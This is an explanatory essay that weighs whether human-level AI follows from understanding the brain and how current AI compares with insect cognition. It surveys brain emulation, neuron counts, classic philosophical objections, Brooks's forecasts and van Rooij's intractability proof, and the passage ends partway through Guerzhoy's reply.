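# Is human-level AI an engineering problem once the brain is understood, and how does current AI compare with an insect?

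## The two claims and the terms needed to judge them

Human-level artificial intelligence (AI) means a machine that can do the full range of intellectual and practical tasks a typical human can. The definition does not require consciousness. People arguing about whether such a machine can be built tend to discuss the human brain, because it is the only known system with all of these abilities. They often discuss insects too, because a bee or a fly copes with the difficulties of survival using a brain of about a cubic millimetre or less.

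Two claims often come up together in arguments about human-level AI. The engineering claim is that the brain is a physical system, so building a machine with human abilities is a technical problem that engineers will solve once scientists understand the brain. The insect claim is that today's AI is still below the level of a bee or a fly. Insect-level cognition here means the set of abilities that one insect brain combines: learning from few examples, applying learned rules, navigating, controlling a body, and coping alone in an open world.

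The two claims are compatible, but neither implies the other. Suppose four people work on the same delivery robot. Ana holds both claims. She thinks science will eventually work out how brains function, and that the robot, which gets stuck behind parked bicycles, is nowhere near a bee. Ben holds only the engineering claim. He agrees with Ana about brains but thinks an AI that can write the robot's software has far surpassed bees. Chloe holds only the insect claim. She agrees with Ana about the robot but doubts that anyone will ever understand a brain well enough to build one. Dev, the most optimistic of the four, holds neither claim. He thinks AI passed insects some time ago and will reach human level without help from neuroscience.

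### Possible, achievable, and by way of the brain

Dev can be an optimist and still reject the engineering claim, because it combines three statements: human-level AI is physically possible, people can build it with achievable effort, and copying or understanding the brain is the way to do it.

Human-level AI is physically possible if no law of nature rules it out, even if building it would take a million years. The philosopher David Chalmers argues that because the brain is a physical system, machines can match it, at least by emulating it.

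Whether people can build the machine with achievable effort is a question of tractability, which has two meanings. In ordinary use, a problem is tractable if people can solve it with the time, money and skill available. In complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much work problems require, it is tractable if the time to solve it grows at most polynomially with its size. For example, a problem with 100 parts takes 10,000 steps if the work grows as the square of the size, which is polynomial growth, but a 31-digit number of steps if the work doubles with each added part. The cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and her colleagues accept that human-like cognition in a machine is possible in principle, but argue that producing it by machine learning is intractable in the complexity-theory sense.

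"Once the brain is understood" can mean that understanding the brain would be enough to build human-level AI, or that nobody will build it before then. Someone can believe the first and deny the second. In the essay *Building Brains on a Computer*, Max Schons, who coordinated a large survey of brain emulation, makes the usual comparison with aeroplanes, which fly with jet engines and a metal frame instead of a bird's feathers and muscles. Schons uses it to explain why a language model, a program trained on text to continue it, can finish a sentence as a person would without working as a brain does. Schons still finds it plausible that people now alive will see a human brain running on a computer, probably within the next few decades, and wants such a model mainly as a tool for science. The computer scientist Richard Sutton holds that general learning methods given more computation have repeatedly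 beaten methods built on people's ideas of how minds work. On the insect claim, the AI researcher Yann LeCun takes a related position, that language models lack the grasp of the physical world that even a cat has.

### Neurons, spikes, synapses and connectomes

A neuron is a cell that receives signals from other cells and sends signals on. Most neurons in a human or insect brain signal over distance with spikes, brief electrical pulses that travel along a fibre called the axon. According to *A Practical Guide to Tuning Spiking Neuronal Dynamics for Computational Neuroscience* (2025), one neuron's spikes all look much alike, so their timing and frequency can carry information but their shape and height do not.

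A synapse is the junction where one neuron passes its signal to another. At a chemical synapse, the arriving spike releases a neurotransmitter, a substance that makes the receiving neuron more or less likely to fire. A single neuron in the cortex of a vertebrate can connect to more than 10,000 others. Nervous systems also signal in other ways. In the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, the best-mapped animal in neuroscience, only a few neurons seem to spike (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025, *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*). Its motor neurons appear to use signals that rise and fall smoothly. Nervous systems also use neuromodulators, chemicals that change how whole groups of neurons respond.

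A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses that join them. To make one, researchers preserve a dead brain with chemicals, cut it into slices that are often tens of nanometres thick, and photograph the slices with an electron microscope. Software then traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) maps the whole brain of a female fruit fly, with 54.5 million synapses between its neurons. Electron microscope images show little about the molecules that help determine how strongly one neuron affects the next, such as the types of receptor at each synapse, so a connectome lacks much of this information.

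### Simulation and emulation

A computer model of a brain can reproduce only the brain's behaviour, or also the internal workings that cause it. Zanichelli and colleagues, following a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, call a model a simulation if it matches a system's outputs, given the same inputs and starting conditions, whatever happens inside the model. They call it an emulation if it matches the outputs through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of biological detail. Whole brain emulation is the emulation of an entire brain.

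Their example is a language model trained on one person's diary. The model learns the statistical patterns of the text and can imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly, so it is a good simulation on the subjects the diary covers. If someone asked it about a childhood memory that the writer never wrote down, it would most likely invent a plausible answer. A true emulation of the writer's brain would contain the physical trace of the memory and could retrieve it, or could report that there was none. More careful training on the same diary would not give the model this ability, because many different brains could have written the same pages, and the diary holds far too little information to work out the state of the writer's brain.

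"At some chosen level of detail" does a lot of work in the definition of emulation, since nobody yet knows which details matter. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore set a minimum. In the web edition, *State of Brain Emulation 2025* by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), a minimal brain emulation has to

- include nearly all the neurons,
- follow an accurate connectome,
- distinguish diverse types of cell,
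- run at the timescale of spikes, and
- use at least "point neurons", models that ignore a cell's branches and treat it as a single spot.

The best-known point neuron is the integrate-and-fire neuron, which sums its inputs, leaks charge over time and fires when its charge crosses a threshold. Even the meaning of "whole brain" is a convention. The full report requires 90% of the neurons, while the web edition requires 95% of both the neurons and the brain's volume. A model that meets the minimum may still be a poor one, because how closely it matches the living brain is measured separately.

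Usage of "simulation" varies, even among people who worked on the same survey. Schons writes in his essay that language models are not brain simulators because their architecture differs from the brain's, but the survey's definition allows a simulation to differ internally from what it simulates. Under either usage, a machine that can do what people can do counts as human-level AI, even if it fails every test of emulation.

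### How many neurons, and how little the number settles

Neuron counts give a first sense of how far apart a worm and a human are, but the familiar figures are less certain than they look. For the fruit fly, Dorkenwald and colleagues counted the neurons they had traced. Raji and Potter (2021), in *The number of neurons in Drosophila and mosquito brains*, instead stained fly brains with a marker for neurons, broke them down into a suspension of cell nuclei and counted the marked nuclei in samples under a microscope. Their total was over 40% higher. For the honeybee, Pfeffer and Wolf (2020), in *Arthropod spatial cognition*, give separate totals for workers and for drones, the males. *Maximized complexity in miniaturized brains*, a study of a tiny wasp, cites another common estimate that falls between the two.

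The human figure of 86 billion neurons comes from four brains, all from men aged 50 to 71. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, calculated that a sample this small can only place the average between 73 and 99 billion. The one other study he found used five brains from elderly women and implies an average between 61 and 73 billion. The two ranges barely touch, and Goriely finds no clear explanation for the difference.

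| Nervous system | Neurons, rounded | Published figures |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm *C. elegans*, whole body | 300 | 300 in hermaphrodites, about 80 more in males |
| Fruit fly, brain | 140,000 | Dorkenwald and colleagues: 139,255; Raji and Potter: 199,380 |
| Honeybee, brain | 1 million | Pfeffer and Wolf: 810,000 (workers), 1,150,000 (drones); *Maximized complexity in miniaturized brains*: 960,000 |
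| Mouse, brain | 70 million | Zanichelli and colleagues: about 70 million |
| Human, brain | 86 billion | Goriely: average between 61 and 99 billion |

The middle column is not a scale of intelligence, as the African elephant shows. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) reports 257 billion neurons in the brain of one adult male, three times the usual human figure. But 97.5% of them are in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that plays a large part in controlling movement. The elephant's cerebral cortex has only 5.6 billion, against about 16 billion in the human cortex. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues conclude that human cognitive abilities are associated with the number of neurons in the cortex, not in the whole brain. They therefore still use neuron counts as a guide, but only for the cortex, which insects do not have.

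The ranking is no clearer among insects. According to the figures Pfeffer and Wolf collect, a cockroach has 1.2 million brain neurons, about 50% more than a worker honeybee. Barrett and Godfrey (2026), in *Sex‐ and Male‐Morph‐Specific Variation in Brain Mass and Cell Number Scaling*, found an average of 1.44 million brain cells in females of *Centris pallida*, a solitary desert bee. Their count includes cells other than neurons, but those make up only about a tenth of brain cells in the insects that Raji and Potter examined, so this bee probably also has more neurons than a worker honeybee. Some wasps and beetles the size of an amoeba can fly, mate and search for hosts or food with about 10,000 brain cells or fewer.

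Body size is part of the explanation. A larger animal has more skin and muscle and larger sense organs, so it needs more neurons to serve them, even if it does nothing cleverer with the signals. *Are bigger brains better?* (2009), a review comparing insects with vertebrates, adds that large brains repeat the same circuits many times. This repetition allows finer perception and more storage but, according to the review, is unlikely to produce new kinds of behaviour. How a brain divides into modules and how the modules connect may matter more. *Transitions in cognitive evolution* (Barron, Halina and Klein, 2023) likewise bases its account of how animal minds evolved on changes in the computational architecture of nervous systems. A human brain has about as many neurons as 100,000 bee brains, but combining that many bee brains without changing their wiring would not produce a human mind.

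### Computing power and artificial neural networks

Computer engineers measure computation in FLOPs. One FLOP is a single floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers with decimal places, and FLOP/s is the number performed each second. A brain does no arithmetic of this kind, so a FLOP/s figure for a brain estimates the computation needed to run a particular model of it, and depends on the model chosen. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that one mouse neuron requires between 0.3 and 4 million FLOP/s, a range that covers models of the neuron as a single point and models that divide it into five compartments. For the whole mouse brain, they estimate around 0.1 petaFLOP/s, or a hundred trillion operations a second. Their web edition gives 5 to 10 petaFLOP/s for the same brain, which is 50 to 100 times as much.

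Most current AI runs on artificial neural networks, whose units took their name and their first design from neurons. An artificial neuron multiplies each input by a number called a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function:

$$y = f(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$$

Here the $x$ values are the inputs, the $w$ values the weights, $b$ a constant offset and $y$ the output. As *More than MACs* (2025) recounts, the output originally stood for a neuron's firing rate, the number of spikes it sends in a given time. Designers later allowed negative outputs, although a firing rate cannot be negative. Standard units of this kind have no spikes or chemistry. The networks also learn differently from brains. In backpropagation, the usual training method, a program compares the network's output with the desired output, works backwards through the layers to calculate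 how much each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it. *The brain as a blueprint* (2025) lists reasons to doubt that brains do this. The error would have to travel backwards through connections that exactly mirror the forward ones, but real synapses generally carry signals one way. Each layer would also need an error signal calculated from the whole network's output, and training would have to be a separate phase from use. These objections apply to the exact procedure, so a brain might still reach a similar result by other means.

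Artificial networks and animals also have different starting points. *A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (2025) contrasts the large datasets behind an artificial network with an animal's evolutionary "pre-training", which gives it abilities such as detecting threats before it has learned anything. Some researchers build spiking neural networks, whose units exchange timed pulses, to get closer to biology. *Complexity Theory meets Ordinary Differential Equations* (2026), which studies how much computation it takes to run these spiking models on digital computers, calls the likeness between ordinary artificial neurons and biological ones a "loose analogy". The name "neural network" is therefore not evidence that today's AI follows the brain's design.

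## The argument that a mind can be built because the brain is a physical system

The engineering claim moves in one step from the brain being a physical system to people building a machine with the same abilities. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, divides that step into smaller ones, in what he calls the emulation argument:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long.
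3. If people emulate this machine, there will be AI.
4. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

By "AI" Chalmers means a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and by "machine" a complex system whose parts obey laws and interact in lawful ways. "Before long" means within centuries. A defeater is anything that stops people from using a capacity they have, such as a nuclear war, a ban or a lack of interest. If every government outlawed brain emulation in 2060 and nobody ever built one, Chalmers's conclusion could still be true, because it applies only if there are no defeaters.

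Chalmers defends each premise briefly. Every other organ appears to be a machine in this sense, and he sees no reason the brain should differ. A computer can simulate microphysical processes, the interactions of a system's smallest parts, to any desired accuracy, so in principle it can emulate any machine by simulating all its parts. He adds that scientists keep getting better at understanding and simulating biological machines, with no apparent limit. The step from emulation to AI is nearly true by definition, because an emulation of a person's brain would behave roughly as a person does.

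The premise about capacity needs the most support, because a simulation that is possible in principle might need a computer larger than anyone could build. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) make the same point in *Whole Brain Emulation* about the physical Church-Turing thesis, the claim that a general-purpose computer can calculate anything a physical process can. They write that even if the thesis is true, it doesn't show that emulating a brain is feasible. They therefore need a reason to think that a much less detailed copy would be enough.

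### Why a copy might not need every atom

Their reason is scale separation. Two levels of a system are separate if someone can predict what happens at the larger scale without tracking the details of the smaller one. Computers are built this way. The Carboncopies Foundation's *Updating the Roadmap to Whole Brain Emulation Part 5* gives the example of a program that runs old Nintendo games on a PC. The program has to reproduce the console's operations on bits, but it can ignore the quality of the silicon in the original chips. Fluid turbulence has no such separation, because small eddies keep changing the large ones.

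Sandberg and Bostrom assume that the brain is more like the console. For example, a simple rule for how strongly a synapse passes on a signal might replace a full model of its chemistry. They also mention evidence that small disturbances can grow, because stimulating a single neuron can influence an animal's decision about what it senses. That result counts against models too coarse to include single neurons, but it doesn't show that a model must include single molecules. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that whole brain emulation would be infeasible if it required modelling the brain at the smallest level of detail.

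*Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* lists eleven levels of detail at which a brain could be modelled, from broad mental functions down to quantum interactions. Models at lower levels require less understanding but much more computing power. The physics of molecules is well known, but simulating every molecule in a brain would take an enormous computer. A model made of a few large mental functions would need little computing power, if anyone knew what the functions were. In an informal poll at a 2007 workshop, most of the invited experts chose levels in the middle of the list, between networks of spiking neurons and models that also track chemical concentrations inside parts of each cell. Two thought a coarser model would do, and two thought the first emulations might need details of protein complexes. The poll shows what a small group interested in emulation considered plausible, and only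 a working emulation could confirm it.

This approach also makes building a mind less dependent on understanding one. According to Sandberg and Bostrom, an emulation needs a database of the brain's parts and connections, plus the local rules by which each part changes from moment to moment. Its builders might never learn how those parts produce intelligence. Chloe could be right that nobody will ever understand a brain, and someone could still build the machine. Sandberg and Bostrom do expect the builders to need some knowledge of brain function, if only to decide which data matter and to check the results.

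To match human abilities, an emulation would only need to be what Sandberg and Bostrom call "species generic", with the full range of human behaviour and learning. It would not need to reproduce most of a particular person's memories and skills. This also removes a worry about chaos. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, with tiny initial differences growing into large ones, so an emulation of one person's brain would soon make different choices from that person. Even then, it would succeed by Sandberg and Bostrom's standard if its choices were ones the person might have made.

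Expert opinion on this premise seems to have become more favourable. In 2010 Chalmers's impression was that most neuroscientists thought forecasts of human brain emulation, such as the inventor Ray Kurzweil's, were too optimistic. In May 2026 the Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, wrote in an article that scientists now see it as "a matter of when, not if", though probably a few decades away. However, the article is about the survey that Schons coordinated, and people who work on emulation are likely to be more hopeful about it than neuroscientists in general.

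### Gödel's theorem and quantum physics

The best-known arguments that the brain is not a machine, or at least not one a computer could imitate, start from a result in logic. A formal system is a fixed set of axioms and rules for deriving theorems, and it is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. In 1931 Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent formal system F that includes basic arithmetic has a sentence G that amounts to "F does not prove G". F cannot prove G, so G is true.

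The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that this result separates people from machines. A computer with a fixed program can only produce the theorems of some formal system. A mathematician who examines that system can construct its sentence G and see that it is true, but the computer can never prove it. The mathematician therefore isn't that computer, and Lucas thought the same reasoning would work against any other computer proposed as a model of the mind.

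The usual reply, which the philosopher Hilary Putnam had already made in 1960, is that the mathematician has established only a conditional statement:

$$\text{if } F \text{ is consistent, then } G \text{ is true}$$

The computer can prove this statement too. To conclude G, the mathematician also has to know that F is consistent. They can manage this for a short list of axioms, but a formal system that captured everything a mathematician could ever work out would be far too large and complex for them to check. It might also be inconsistent, since people make mistakes and hold contradictory beliefs. Even if Lucas were right, he would have shown only that computers fall short in an unusual skill. Human-level AI has to match a typical person, who has never proved anything about a formal system.

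The physicist Roger Penrose defends a version of Lucas's argument and looks for the physical process that would make it true. He suggests that the brain uses quantum effects that no computer program can reproduce, and that explaining them will take physics nobody has yet worked out. He and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff propose that these effects occur in microtubules, protein tubes that help cells keep their shape.

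Sandberg and Bostrom reported in 2008 that there was no evidence of quantum effects in the brain beyond those in ordinary chemistry. They cite the physicist Max Tegmark's calculation that a delicate quantum state in the brain would last between 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹³ seconds before its warm, wet surroundings destroyed it. Neurons work in thousandths of a second, so even the longest-lived of these states would vanish about ten billion times too fast to affect them. Supporters of the quantum proposal reply that some mechanism may protect the states, but they must still show that such a mechanism exists and that the brain uses it to think.

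If the brain were an ordinary quantum computer, emulating it would be much harder but not impossible. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that with one quantum bit in each microtubule, the brain would hold about 10¹⁶ quantum bits. No conventional computer could keep track of that many, but a large enough quantum computer could. Penrose goes further and proposes that the brain does something no conventional computer could calculate, even with unlimited time and memory. Ordinary quantum computers couldn't calculate it either. But as Chalmers points out, Penrose still treats the brain as a mechanical system. So although Penrose's proposal is an objection to building a mind out of today's kind of computer, engineers might one day build one with a device that uses the same unknown physics.

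A more common doubt is that brains are analogue, with voltages that vary continuously, while computers store numbers in steps. But a 16-bit number has 65,536 possible values, so it can represent a 100-millivolt range in steps of about 1.5 microvolts. Recordings of brain tissue have background noise of tens of microvolts. Sandberg and Bostrom conclude that differences well below the brain's own noise can't matter much to how it works. A programmer can add randomness where it matters.

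A copy of the physical brain might still fail to act like a person if the mind is partly non-physical and acts on the brain, as René Descartes believed. Chalmers takes this possibility seriously and does not call the matter settled. He has some sympathy with the view that consciousness is non-physical, but he sees little evidence that anything non-physical affects behaviour in a way that no machine could copy.

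### Objections about understanding and objections about skill

The philosopher John Searle agreed that the brain is a machine, but denied that running the right program is enough to give a machine a mind. In a thought experiment from 1980, he imagined a room containing a man who knows no Chinese. People pass in questions written in Chinese, and the man uses a rulebook for matching symbols to produce good answers. Searle argued that the man does everything a computer does when it runs a program, yet still understands no Chinese.

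Some of Searle's critics replied that a program copying the firing of every neuron in a native Chinese speaker's brain would understand Chinese if the speaker does. Searle responded by replacing the man's rulebook with a huge system of water pipes, in which each junction stands for a synapse. The man opens and closes valves in the same pattern as the speaker's neurons fire, until the right answer comes out. He still doesn't understand Chinese, and Searle thought it absurd to say that the pipes do. Just as a computer model of a storm can't make anyone wet, he argued, pipes that copy the pattern of the firing don't have the brain's physical power to produce understanding.

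Many philosophers reply that Searle should look for understanding in the whole system, since the man is only one part of it, and no single neuron in a Chinese speaker's head understands Chinese either. Searle answered that the man could memorise the whole system and work through it in his head, and would still understand nothing. Chalmers sides with the critics, arguing that a system with the same internal computational structure as a brain would have the same understanding and consciousness.

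Whoever is right, the pipes give correct answers. A patient who asked in Chinese how many tablets to take would get the same advice from the pipes as from the native speaker. Searle's objection is about consciousness and understanding and sets no limit on what a machine can do, so it is not an objection to human-level AI as defined here. Chalmers therefore puts it aside by measuring intelligence through behaviour alone.

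The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, by contrast, raised an objection about ability. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he argued that human intelligence depends on having a body and on a background of practical skill that nobody can write down as facts and rules. For example, people in a crowded lift stand a suitable distance apart without having learned a rule about it. A programmer writing such a rule would need exceptions for small children, wheelchairs and people with wet umbrellas, and those exceptions would need further exceptions.

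Dreyfus's argument has held up well against the kind of AI he was criticising. The computer scientist Peter Kassan, a sceptic about AI in general, describes Cyc, a project that began in 1984 to type common-sense knowledge into a computer. Its founder, Douglas Lenat, expected it to have human-level breadth and depth of knowledge by 2001. His main co-worker, R. V. Guha, left in 1994 and said a year later that people generally saw Cyc as a failure. Kassan also notes that beginners follow explicit rules but experts respond to patterns they recognise, so a program built from rules can only copy a beginner.

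A brain emulation would contain the connections between neurons that store a person's skills, whether or not anyone could put those skills into words, rather than a list of rules about lifts. Dreyfus denied that the brain works by following rules about symbols but, as Chalmers observes, he allowed that it might be mechanical in some other way. The same answer applies to artificial neural networks, which learn from examples.

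Dreyfus's argument about the body is harder to dismiss. Sandberg and Bostrom assume that an emulation needs only the brain, some parts of the body and perhaps a simulated environment. They admit that because neurons in the spinal cord also learn, an emulated brain attached to a standard cord might spend months almost paralysed while the two adapted to each other. Emulating the cord's 13.5 million neurons as well would add little to the work of emulating the brain. They also expect to need a model of body chemistry covering at most about 2,500 compounds. If they are right, Dreyfus has identified extra parts that engineers must build. His case would be stronger if human skill depended on the whole body in detail, which nobody has tested.

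### The brain as an existence proof

Many argue more briefly that people must be able to build human-level intelligence because human brains exist. Engineers call a working example like this an existence proof. Chalmers similarly argues that since natural selection produced human intelligence without foresight, people, who can plan, ought to be able to produce it much faster. He concedes that an opponent could answer that evolution was extraordinarily lucky or needed a history too complicated to repeat.

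An existence proof shows that something is possible, but not how hard it is. The Sun proves that nuclear fusion is possible, but it holds its fuel together with the gravity of a mass about 330,000 times the Earth's. Engineers can't do that, so they have to confine the fuel with magnets or compress it with lasers. The roboticist Rodney Brooks observed in 2018 that controlled fusion had been described as forty years away for over sixty years.

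The brain is a more encouraging example than the Sun in one respect. It weighs about 1.4 kilograms, is made of common elements and works at body temperature, so human-level intelligence clearly doesn't require anything enormous or extreme. But the difficulty may lie in finding the design. Dolphins also have an impressive brain to study, yet Brooks remarks in *Steps Toward Super Intelligence I, How We Got Here* that people would be very surprised to see a robot dolphin that living dolphins had designed and built. He thinks humans might also not be intelligent enough to build their own equal, though he considers it more likely that the job is just very hard.

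In another essay, Brooks compares building human-level AI to leaving the Earth. If the planet were twice as wide and equally dense, its surface gravity would be twice as strong, and today's chemical rockets probably couldn't put people into orbit. Engineers can calculate this because they know how rockets work, but Brooks argues that nobody can do the equivalent for human-level AI because nobody knows what the technology will look like.

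Someone can accept that the brain is physical and still reject confident forecasts of human-level AI. The blog Rationally Speaking (2009) took this position in response to a talk by Chalmers, arguing that machines already exceeded the human mind in computing power and speed but were nowhere near intelligent. In a paper the following year, Chalmers agreed with much of this. He named software as the main bottleneck and said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, though he thought it more likely than not before 2100.

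### Brooks's estimate of hundreds of years

Brooks expects human-level AI to take much longer. His 2018 essay compares it with other problems that took a long time to solve. Albert Einstein predicted gravitational waves in 1916, Rainer Weiss sketched the method that eventually worked for detecting them in 1967, and physicists first detected them in 2015. Chemistry took thousands of years to develop, even though people hoped to use it to turn lead into gold. Brooks suspects that human-level AI is more complex than any of these and will take hundreds of years.

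Brooks's examples show that a problem can stay unsolved for a century even when capable people work on it and the reward is large. But he chose only slow cases, so they can't show that human-level AI is such a problem. Physicists, by contrast, had a working reactor four years after they discovered nuclear fission at the end of 1938. Someone in 1938 who knew the history of chemistry and electricity would have had trouble guessing which one fission would resemble.

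In *AGI Has Been Delayed* (2019), Brooks also argues from self-driving cars that a machine with all human abilities must be able to drive, so it can't arrive before cars that drive themselves anywhere. Chris Urmson, who had led Google's self-driving project, expected such cars to spread over the next 30 to 50 years. The logic is sound, but the predicted delay depends entirely on Urmson's forecast. It also wouldn't hold if a general AI arrived by some other route and could drive as soon as it was finished.

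Brooks has given several dates over the years, and they have moved later.

- For a survey in IEEE Spectrum's *Human-Level AI Is Right Around the Corner—or Hundreds of Years Away*, he answered "well over 100 years" and possibly many hundreds. He had changed the question, however, to ask about machines as intelligent and as conscious as humans, which is a higher standard than human-level AI.
- In 2018 he told the writer Martin Ford 2200. This was the latest of the 18 guesses that Ford collected, in the extract published by Packt, and the earliest was Kurzweil's 2029.
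- In 2019 he wrote that he wished he had said 2300, the date he was by then using in his talks.
- In 2025 he told the journalist Om Malik that it "could be 300 years away", in a passage that *best thing i read this week* (2025) quotes.

His reason in 2025 was that researchers may be working with "the wrong kind of stuff". Isaac Newton could never have made gold by alchemy, because turning one element into another requires changing the atomic nucleus, and nobody in Newton's time knew that atoms had nuclei.

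Brooks's posts from the middle of 2026 give no new date for human-level AI. *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* leaves several related forecasts open: no AI with the continuous existence of a mouse before 2030, no robot that seems as intelligent and attentive as a dog before 2048, and none that understands people as a six-year-old does before 2050. Brooks also explains that if something like the predicted technology arrives sooner than he expected, he may still count himself right if it isn't what its promoters had promised. He applies this to Waymo's driverless taxis, which remote workers can guide when the cars get stuck. The distinction is reasonable, but it makes his forecasts harder to prove wrong.

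The argument that human-level AI is centuries away depends on how many ideas are missing. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks estimates that a new research idea usually takes ten to twenty years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, and sometimes much longer. He counts about sixty years of research behind today's language models, which descend from mathematical models of neurons first published in 1943. If human-level AI needed only one more idea of the usual kind, his figures would put a demonstration within a couple of decades. An estimate of three hundred years makes sense only if researchers need a long series of discoveries, or one as deep as that of the atomic nucleus. Brooks may be right that they do, but the existence of the brain can't settle the question.

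### Copying a brain or learning its principles

Engineers could use neuroscience to copy a brain, as Sandberg and Bostrom propose, or to learn how it works and build something else on the same principles. Suppose they want a machine that can recognise a face after one meeting. They could record the relevant neurons and synapses and reproduce them, or they could find out how the brain stores a new face without damaging its memory of old ones and write a program that does this in whatever way suits a computer.

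Knowing the principles would also make the machine easier to improve. Chalmers notes that people who had written a learning program could then write a better one, while copying a brain more accurately would not make the copy more intelligent.

At a conference in 2017, the neuroscientist Tomaso Poggio said that nobody knew how to make a broad intelligence like a human's and that "gluing together" programs for separate tasks wouldn't produce one. According to MIT Technology Review, he expected the next breakthroughs in AI to come from neuroscience, and he was leading a ten-year, $50 million programme at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to study how the brain produces visual awareness. But the largest advance since then, language models, came mainly from new network designs, more data and more computing power, with little help from new discoveries about the brain. He could still be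 right about abilities that language models lack.

Jeff Hawkins, who invented the PalmPilot handheld computer, made a similar bet in 2005 when he founded Numenta to build intelligent machines based on neuroscience. According to Kassan, Hawkins planned to give a machine artificial senses and let it learn a model of its world, notice analogies and make predictions.

Kassan thought the plan would fail, first because neuroscience had no unifying theory, so nobody knew what to build. To him, researchers seemed to understand less as they learned more. Within thirty years, estimates of the number of neurons in the brain had risen from at most ten billion to 100 billion, and glial cells, which scientists had thought provided only structural support, had turned out to do more. Researchers had also mapped the roughly 300 neurons of *C. elegans* without producing a working model of them.

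His other reasons were about size. He put the number of synapses in the human cortex at about a thousand trillion and estimated that describing each one would take at least ten thousand numbers. Even with one line of code per synapse, the program would be about 25 million times as long as Microsoft Windows. At the usual rate of programming errors, it would contain about 20 trillion of them. No one could test it fully, because the number of on-off combinations of the light-sensitive cells in one eye has at least 38 million digits.

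In his argument about code, Kassan confuses a program with its data. A brain model would use the same few equations for millions of synapses and store the differences between them as numbers, just as a photo viewer uses the same code for every pixel. Kassan acknowledges that the program itself might be simple, but says the distinction doesn't matter. It matters a great deal to his count of errors, because he bases that count on software that people write by hand. Mistakes in scanning a brain would be a more realistic worry. His argument about testing rules out too much, because by his own figures nobody could fully test a network with an eight-by-eight input grid, and nobody tests a human driver on every possible view of a road.

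Kassan's points about size also apply mainly to people who want to copy a brain. Hawkins did not plan to reproduce a thousand trillion synapses, so the number is no obstacle to him. The lack of a theory is a serious problem for Hawkins and Poggio, who hope to use one, but a smaller problem for Sandberg and Bostrom, who think a brain's parts and local rules might be enough. Kassan's complaint that nobody could model even a worm applies to both groups, because anyone who could copy or explain nervous systems should be able to start with the worm's 300 neurons.

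## Whether human-level AI could be possible in principle but out of practical reach

Brooks and Kassan argue from history and from gaps in neuroscience. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) go further in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They claim a mathematical proof that machine learning can't find a program that behaves like a person in any realistic amount of time. They grant that such a program could exist, because they accept that thinking is a kind of computation.

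### What the engineer has to do

In one thought experiment, an engineer, Dr Ingenia, wants to build a human-like AI from records of what people do. Each record pairs a situation with something a person did in it, both written as strings of 0s and 1s. Ingenia can collect records freely, and none of them contain errors. Ingenia can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. The finished program only has to fit within a fixed amount of memory.

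Van Rooij and colleagues call this problem AI-by-Learning, and they set a very low bar for solving it. Let $B$ be the set of all possible behaviours and $B_s$ the ones a person might show in situation $s$. A program that picked at random would choose a human-like behaviour with probability $|B_s|/|B|$. Ingenia's program $A$ has to do slightly better:

$$\Pr[A(s) \in B_s] \ge \frac{|B_s|}{|B|} + \varepsilon(n)$$

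Here $n$ is the number of bits needed to describe a situation, and $\varepsilon(n)$ is the program's advantage over guessing. The advantage can shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of $n$. Suppose situations take 100 bits to describe, and two of the eight possible behaviours are ones a person might choose. A random guess picks one of those two 25% of the time. If the fixed power is 2, the required advantage is one in 10,000, so a program that acts like a person 25.01% of the time is good enough. The learning method can also fail on most attempts, as long as its chance of success doesn't shrink too fast.

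### The proof, step by step

Computer scientists often prove that a problem is hard by a reduction, which shows that a fast solution to it would also solve another problem already known to be hard. The known hard problem here is Perfect-vs-Chance, from a 2022 result by Shuichi Hirahara. The input is a set of random examples, each a string of bits labelled 0 or 1. It is guaranteed that either a short, efficient program can predict every label, or no program that short can predict the labels noticeably better than a coin toss, and the task is to work out which.

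The reduction goes like this:

1. Suppose Ingenia has a fast method for AI-by-Learning.
2. Give the method the examples from any Perfect-vs-Chance problem, with the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours.
3. Test the program that comes out on fresh examples.
4. Repeat this many times and keep the best program.
5. If the best program clearly beats a coin toss, answer "perfect". Otherwise, answer "chance".

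If a perfect program exists, Ingenia's method must sometimes find a program that beats a coin toss, and with enough repetitions it is very unlikely to miss every time. If no short program can beat a coin toss, the method will never find one. Every step is fast, so Ingenia could quickly solve Perfect-vs-Chance. But that problem has no fast solution, so Ingenia's method can't exist. Like most results of this kind, the argument relies on the unproven but widely accepted assumption that NP-hard problems, a large family of difficult problems, have no fast solutions.

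Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind, and they call such systems "decoys". They apply the same reasoning to single abilities such as language and perception. They argue that building a mind in pieces wouldn't help, because making the pieces quickly and joining them would itself be a fast way to make the whole mind.

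### Human behaviour is not arbitrary data

The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy thinks the proof fails at the second step, as he explains in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024). ("AGI" stands for artificial general intelligence, here meaning human-level AI.) He points out that Ingenia's method only had to learn from human behaviour, but the reduction gives it examples that may have nothing to do with people. Those examples could follow any pattern that a computer can generate in a reasonable time. A method might work well on human behaviour and fail on these, just as someone can learn to read messy handwriting without being able to break a cipher.

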